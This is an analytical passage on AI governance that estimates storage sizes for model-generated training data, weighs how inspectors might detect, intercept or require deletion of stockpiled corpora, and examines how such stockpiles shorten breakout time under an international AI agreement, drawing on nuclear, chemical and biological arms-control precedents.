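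Some developers do use full probabilities, but they rarely need to archive them. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a training loop that needs the scores behind those probabilities only briefly, and the engineers kept each teacher's last internal state instead. Khanbayov and Kurban show that for Qwen3-8B, this state takes up 8,192 bytes per token, compared with 303,872 for the full set of scores. Anyone who has the teacher's output layer, the last table of weights, can recalculate the scores exactly from the state. A corpus of 500 billion such states would take up about 4 petabytes.

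A developer that still has the whole teacher can store only the text and run the teacher over it when training begins. For a teacher with 50 billion active parameters, this takes 5 × 10²² FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count this computation towards the training run, but if it were done a year earlier it would pass as inference. A rule like theirs therefore gives developers a reason to store probabilities despite their size.

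| What the file keeps | Bytes per token | Size for 500 billion tokens | 28-terabyte drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4 | 2 terabytes | 1 |
| 12 sampled tokens with probabilities | 72 | 36 terabytes | 2 |
| 50 likeliest tokens with probabilities | 300 | 150 terabytes | 6 |
| 256 likeliest tokens, compressed | About 880 | 440 terabytes | 16 |
| Teacher's last internal state | 8,192 | 4.1 petabytes | 147 |
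| All 128,000 probabilities | 256,000 | 128 petabytes | About 4,600 |

### Compression, agents and video

Ordinary compression software shrinks most text to about a third of its size, so the 2 terabytes become roughly 700 gigabytes. A language model can compress the text much further because it can predict most of what another model wrote. The method, arithmetic coding, encodes more probable tokens in fewer bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

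In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to compress chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of the size of the plain token numbers, or 9 per cent after adapting the model to each subject. At those rates, the whole corpus would take up 0.1 to 0.2 terabytes and fit on a memory card.

Compressing the corpus this way takes about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and decompressing it takes the same amount. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about five days for each. According to *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026), the model, tokenizer and settings must be identical for both steps. Rinberg and colleagues warn that even a small numerical difference can corrupt everything decoded after it. Cankaya developed a way for verifiers to rerun a model's calculations exactly, which would help here too.

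Agent records take up a lot of space mainly when developers store them carelessly. At OpenRouter's averages of 112 turns and 86,200 tokens per request, saving every request in full produces nearly 10 million tokens per conversation, most of them repeats. A single transcript of the same conversation might come to 170,000 tokens, and 2 terabytes would hold almost three million such transcripts. If the agent also worked from screenshots and the developer kept a 200-kilobyte image for every turn, the collection would grow to about 65 terabytes.

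Video takes much more space. At five megabits a second, a common rate for compressed video, a million hours fill about 2.3 petabytes, or roughly 80 drives.

### What a search could find

An AI data centre may have to store far more data than any of these files contains to comply with an agreement. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 chips would need up to 1,260 petabytes to keep a year of outgoing traffic for audits. They consider that affordable, because the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. The storage estimate is deliberately pessimistic, as it assumes 200 bytes of packaging around every token. Even the bare text would take up about 25 petabytes, more than 10,000 times the size of the 500-billion-token corpus.

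Inspectors at a declared site could plausibly find a full archive of probabilities. It would need about 4,600 drives, which would cost about €2.3 million and leave purchase records, and few businesses have a reason to keep one. Inspectors might also find 4 petabytes of internal states or a large video collection if the operator had to account for every drive and unlock any encrypted ones. Without the right to demand keys, they would learn little, because a well-encrypted file looks like random data whatever it contains, and operators have good reason to encrypt customer records.

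A few hundred terabytes of partial probabilities would be much harder to find, because they fit on sixteen drives in one storage server. Inspectors could not realistically find a text corpus unless somebody told them where to look. The operator could keep it in an office, a home or another country, where a search of the data centre would miss it. Even a successful search might be inconclusive, because anyone could already have downloaded FinePhrase, and a drive full of model-written answers may be an ordinary customer log.

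Searches could still catch a careless operator that leaves a labelled dataset on its main storage system. They would also help after a tip from an engineer, because inspectors could then seize one drive and compare its contents with the recorded outputs.

### Catching the data in transit

A corpus made on monitored chips has to leave them before it can reach a training cluster elsewhere. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a network speed limit of 1 megabyte a second. At that speed, one link would take almost five years to transfer 150 terabytes of partial probabilities and about 4,000 years to transfer the full 128 petabytes. The plain text would take 23 days, and the packed version one or two.

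A large site has to send text out much faster than that, because text is its product. Cankaya and colleagues assume that 100,000 chips produce 200 million tokens a second. At that rate, the site would send out 500 billion tokens in about 42 minutes, or about 3 per cent of a day's output. A network tap would record the traffic, but the site could send the corpus as answers to a cooperative customer. It could send some partial probabilities in the same way. OpenAI's standard response format, which Cankaya and colleagues use in their estimate, has a field for token probabilities, though it is empty in their example.

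Limits on the speed of outgoing data are better suited to protecting a model's weights than to controlling training data. Weights are harder to compress than text, so Rinberg and colleagues point out that a defender can compress the outgoing answers and set a tighter limit without cutting customers off. This doesn't help an agreement about training data, because the answers that still get through are the training data.

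They also suggest a much stricter design, in which the strongest model never sends out text. A weaker model outside the boundary writes the answer and sends ten yes-or-no questions to the strong model, which returns one bit for each. In their tests, the weak model then solved 23 to 72 per cent of the easier problems that only the strong model had solved before, and 7 to 38 per cent of the harder ones.

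This would stop outsiders from collecting the strong model's reasoning, but it would make the service considerably worse. The results also look better than they should, because the strong model had access to the correct answer when it replied. On several tests, the weak model improved nearly as much by answering its own questions. The operator could still have the strong model write a corpus and keep it inside the boundary.

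Data can also leave the building on physical drives. Carrying out one 28-terabyte drive each day moves an average of 324 megabytes a second, over three hundred times what the capped link allows. Guards would have to search people and equipment as carefully as the taps check the traffic.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

An agreement could require companies to delete generated data. But to prove that no copy remained, an operator would have to account for every device that could hold one, including devices the inspectors do not know about.

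An operator can make an encrypted corpus unreadable by destroying every copy of the key, which is quicker than overwriting the drives, but nobody can prove that no copy remains. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, so it is even easier to copy than the corpus.

Inspectors could have good evidence of deletion if the data had never left a sealed site and they had a complete list of the storage devices inside. They could then watch the operator destroy or overwrite all of them. An agreement could require companies to keep the output of large internal jobs within such a site. This wouldn't work for customer answers, which leave the site by design.

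Deletion also conflicts with the audit archive that Cankaya and colleagues require. Their storage estimate assumes an operator keeps this archive for a year, and deleting it on schedule would not remove a copy made in the second month.

A deletion rule would still have some value, because it would make keeping a copy a violation, which a single drive or an engineer's testimony could prove. Honest companies would presumably comply. But as long as the teacher model remained in use, deleting the corpus would delay a company very little. A site with 100,000 chips could generate another two trillion tokens in under three hours, and then filter them down to 500 billion again.

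## Stockpiling generated data for the end of an agreement

If a large site can replace a two-trillion-token corpus in under three hours, a government that expects an agreement to end gains little by stockpiling data that is quick to make. But other data takes months to generate, and a party that generated it during the agreement could start training on the first day afterwards without ever having broken a training limit.

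The usual measure of this danger is breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control. It is how long a state takes to obtain the forbidden system after deciding to leave or break an agreement. The other parties have to notice and respond within that time.

### The parts of breakout time

A state that wants to train a forbidden model needs chips, algorithms, training data and time for the training run. If it has no chips, obtaining them takes by far the longest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a state might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure if governments decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain behind them. A state that already has chips might break out quickly. Algorithms may take no time, because the state can use the ones it had before the agreement. Generating data and training the model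 use the same chips, so a state without a corpus has to generate one first or divide its chips between the two.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a pause changes breakout time, which is how long a follower that secretly resumed work would need to reach the leader's frozen level. The follower starts six months behind, and both sides stop improving their models while their stocks of chips keep growing. Breakout would take 12 months if the follower resumed on the first day, 8.6 months after a year of the pause, and 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap between the models wouldn't have changed. In Gan's main example, monitoring is worthwhile for both sides only while breakout would take at least 6.9 months, which holds until month 18.9. That date depends on assumed stakes and costs, so it illustrates the effect and doesn't predict how long a real treaty would last.

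Gan's model leaves out stored data, but a corpus would also shorten the follower's time. Saving the follower one month would have the same effect as a one-month delay in the leader's response, which brings the date forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

### How much time a ready corpus saves

When the same chips would generate the data and train on it, a ready corpus saves generation's share of the total compute. By the rules of thumb, for a single training pass:

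Share saved = 1 / (1 + 3*k* × Nₛ/Nₜ)

Here *k* is the fraction of the output the developer keeps, and Nₛ and Nₜ are the numbers of active parameters in the student and teacher. If the models are the same size, the saving is 25 per cent when the developer keeps everything, 77 per cent when it keeps one attempt in ten and 99.7 per cent when it keeps one in a thousand.

Suppose a state has 10,000 H100s when it leaves an agreement and runs them at 40 per cent of peak speed, which gives about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day. The table shows three jobs it might run. The first uses a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, and in the other two the teacher is the same size as the student.

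| Job | Generation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| New model with 200 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens, one third of them rewritten web pages | 5 hours | 105 days |
| Existing model with 100 billion active parameters, 100 billion tokens of checked solutions, one attempt in ten kept | 14 hours | 4 hours |
| The same, with one attempt in a thousand kept | 58 days | 4 hours |

A stockpile of rewritten pages would save this state almost no time. With a stockpile of solutions to very hard problems, the state could train the new model and then teach it from those solutions in about 106 days instead of 164.

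The 58-day figure is based on each chip generating 2,000 tokens a second, the worst-case speed from Cankaya and colleagues. At a tenth of that speed, generation would take more than a year and a half. During a five-year agreement, the state could have generated the same amount of data with 320 chips at the faster speed or 3,200 at the slower one.

A stockpile saves less time if the state has more chips when it leaves the agreement. With 100,000 H100s, the saving falls from 58 days to six. Stockpiling is therefore most useful to a state that expects to be short of chips.

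It also shortens the warning that other parties get. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A state that left openly and had no corpus would spend two months generating one while its rivals decided what to do. With a corpus ready, it could finish the last job in the table in an afternoon. (That run is below the MIRI draft's ban on further training, so the state could do it during the agreement, but only by showing inspectors the data.)

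The calculation assumes that the state can generate all the data in advance with a model it already has. In the repeated cycles of amplification and distillation described earlier, each round needs the model produced by the previous one, so a state with a frozen model can stockpile data for only the first round.

### How generated data ages

Developers keep using generated text for at least a year or so. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists a generated mathematics set from NVIDIA, which was used five times in training and made up about 4 per cent of the total data. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 models generated the collection this set comes from, and both were more than a year old by then. This may show only that old text is convenient, since the developers could download it free.

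Tests of rewritten text suggest that the instructions given to the model matter more than when the text was generated. Niklaus and colleagues trained small models on several generated datasets. The model trained on Cosmopedia, from 2024, had an average score of 10.3, and the one trained on SYNTH, from 2025, had 10.0. Text generated with their best new instruction led to a score of 15.3. Since small models rewrite text about as well as large ones, an old model with good instructions should still write useful text.

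A newer or stronger teacher doesn't reliably write better reasoning examples. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), students trained on examples from QwQ-32B scored higher than those trained on examples from DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points in code and 2.6 in mathematics, although R1 was the better model on average. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), the student averaged 80.6 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as its teacher and 81.0 per cent with the newer V4-Flash. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be chance.

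A poor match between the data and the student model can do more harm than an old teacher model. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, trained Qwen3-8B, which had already had extensive reasoning training, on answers to programming questions from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Its score on one programming test fell from 18.8 to 8.7 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to the difference in writing style between the two models. When the teacher wrote only the technical parts of the answers and the student wrote the phrases between them, the score rose to 25.4 per cent. A state can't use this method to stockpile data for a future model, because the student has to exist while the data is being written. But Huang and colleagues think that style does little harm to a model that hasn't yet had extensive reasoning training, and a state that trained a new model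 after an agreement ended would start with such a model.

Stockpiled questions stay useful longer than their answers. Huang and colleagues took their questions from older datasets and discarded the old answers. NVIDIA did much the same for *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), giving the prompts from an earlier model's training to a newer version of DeepSeek-R1. Problems whose answers can be checked automatically don't depend on any teacher, and a proof checker will be just as reliable in ten years. Such problems do stop being useful once a model solves them every time, and *Not All Prompts Are Equal* (2026) describes having a teacher rewrite the ones that no longer help. A useful stockpile would therefore consist largely of problems and practice environments that its owner's current model rarely solves.

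A freeze on new models slows all of this ageing. If nobody may train a better teacher model, solutions written in the first year of an agreement will be nearly as good as those written in the fifth, apart from improvements in prompting. The stockpiled solutions lose value once the first new model can write better ones, but by then they will have helped to train it.

### Why rollouts are harder to store

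Because rollouts go stale quickly, a stockpile can't replace most of the work in reinforcement learning, but researchers have found ways to recover some of its value. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the opening of an old correct solution, had it finish the problem and trained it only on the part it wrote. The best alternative was to train on the old solutions before doing ordinary reinforcement learning. The new method reached the same reward with half the compute, counting the compute used to find the old solutions. It also worked when those solutions came from a different family of models, so a stockpile can help train a model from outside the family that generated it.

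*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) trained smaller students on a teacher's saved rollouts. When the rollouts were carefully selected, the students did about as well on average as students trained on fresh ones, but careless reuse gave worse results. The models in both studies were small. If the results hold for larger models, a stockpile could shorten the reinforcement learning stage considerably, but the state would still have to generate new rollouts after leaving the agreement.

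### Stocks in arms control

Arms control has long dealt with materials that are legal to hold but bring a weapon closer. Enriching uranium to the low level used in power stations already takes well over half the work of making it bomb-grade. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore limited the number of centrifuges Iran could run and let it keep only 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. The aim was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to a year. Iran shipped most of its stock to Russia, and inspectors could weigh the rest.

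The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them. Each member may keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous agents for purposes such as medical research and protection. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared weapons had been destroyed, but it is harder for them to confirm that a declaration is complete. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013, and inspectors were still asking about gaps a decade later.

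Biological material is the closest comparison to generated data. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it sets no numerical limit. A limit would mean little, because a laboratory can grow a large batch from one vial. Daley notes that the same fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the convention still has no standing inspection system. Disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls helped defeat the attempt to create one.

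Data is harder still to account for. Nuclear inspectors compare what enters a plant with what leaves it, and a shortfall suggests cheating. Copying a corpus leaves no shortfall. Iran reduced its uranium stock by shipping uranium abroad, but the owner of a corpus can send it abroad and still keep a copy. One corpus can also train any number of models, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. A corpus is harder to watch for than a missile, which has to leave by truck, because the corpus can be sent out as answers to customers.

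The limit on centrifuges is a better model for AI than the limit on uranium. Inspectors can count chips and, with the right equipment, the tokens those chips produce, but they can't count copies of a file.

### Rules for the end of an agreement

If both sides have stockpiles when an agreement ends, neither would gain much of a lead, but both would advance faster. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post about the AI Futures Project's proposal, warns that a badly run pause can leave more compute in the world, which it calls "dry tinder", and so cause a faster and more dangerous takeoff later. Stored data would add to that risk. Each side would also have a reason to stockpile in case the other did. Data, unlike uranium, can be copied, so the parties could remove any advantage by exchanging copies of their stockpiles, but they would give up trade secrets and speed up each other's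 progress.

Requiring developers to declare their stocks would at least help each side estimate the other's breakout time. A developer would report each corpus's size, the model that generated it and the fraction of the output kept, and the formula above would give a rough estimate of the time saved. An engineer could report any corpus the developer left out. A cap on stocks would add little, because no developer can prove that it has deleted every copy.

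A ban on bulk generation without a customer would work best against heavily filtered data, which saves the most time. To keep 100 billion tokens at a rate of one attempt in a thousand, a developer has to generate 100 trillion. Under the earlier assumption about Google's traffic, that is about three months of its models' total output. The developer would have to spread the work over years or find friendly customers to order it. Ordinary customer logs would be a poor substitute, because few customers request a thousand solutions to the same hard problem. Lightly filtered data would be much easier to hide but would save only hours.

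The parties could also end the limits gradually. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that developers who expect no renewal could prepare before the limits expire, and that the parties might have to amend the limits to cover this. If the parties raised the training limit in steps, inspectors would still be in place when developers began to use their stockpiles, and could ask to see the data. If the rules also counted the compute used to generate data, the most heavily filtered corpus in the example would add 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a training run of 6 × 10²² FLOP. The state couldn't use all of that corpus until the limit had risen above the total. But raising the limit in steps requires the parties to keep agreeing, so negotiators might also want reporting duties that continue for a year or more if the limits lapse.

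Withdrawal by one state needs different rules. The same paper recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. That reasoning is weaker for a state that already has chips and data, since it has nothing to build. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must remove its large clusters and chip-making equipment or disable them permanently. The draft doesn't mention stored data here and probably doesn't need to, because a corpus is useless without chips. But a state that leaves in bad faith may refuse to give up its chips. The draft's notes suggest mutual off-switches like those discussed earlier, which would be more effective against a stockpile than any rule about data, if both governments accepted them.

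Inspection deadlines should also get shorter as an agreement ages. In Gan's model, noticing a secret restart after ten months is soon enough at the beginning of the pause, but a year into the pause, the same delay would let the follower overtake the leader. With stockpiles, deadlines would need to be even shorter, and the parties could set them sensibly only if they knew roughly what each side had stored.
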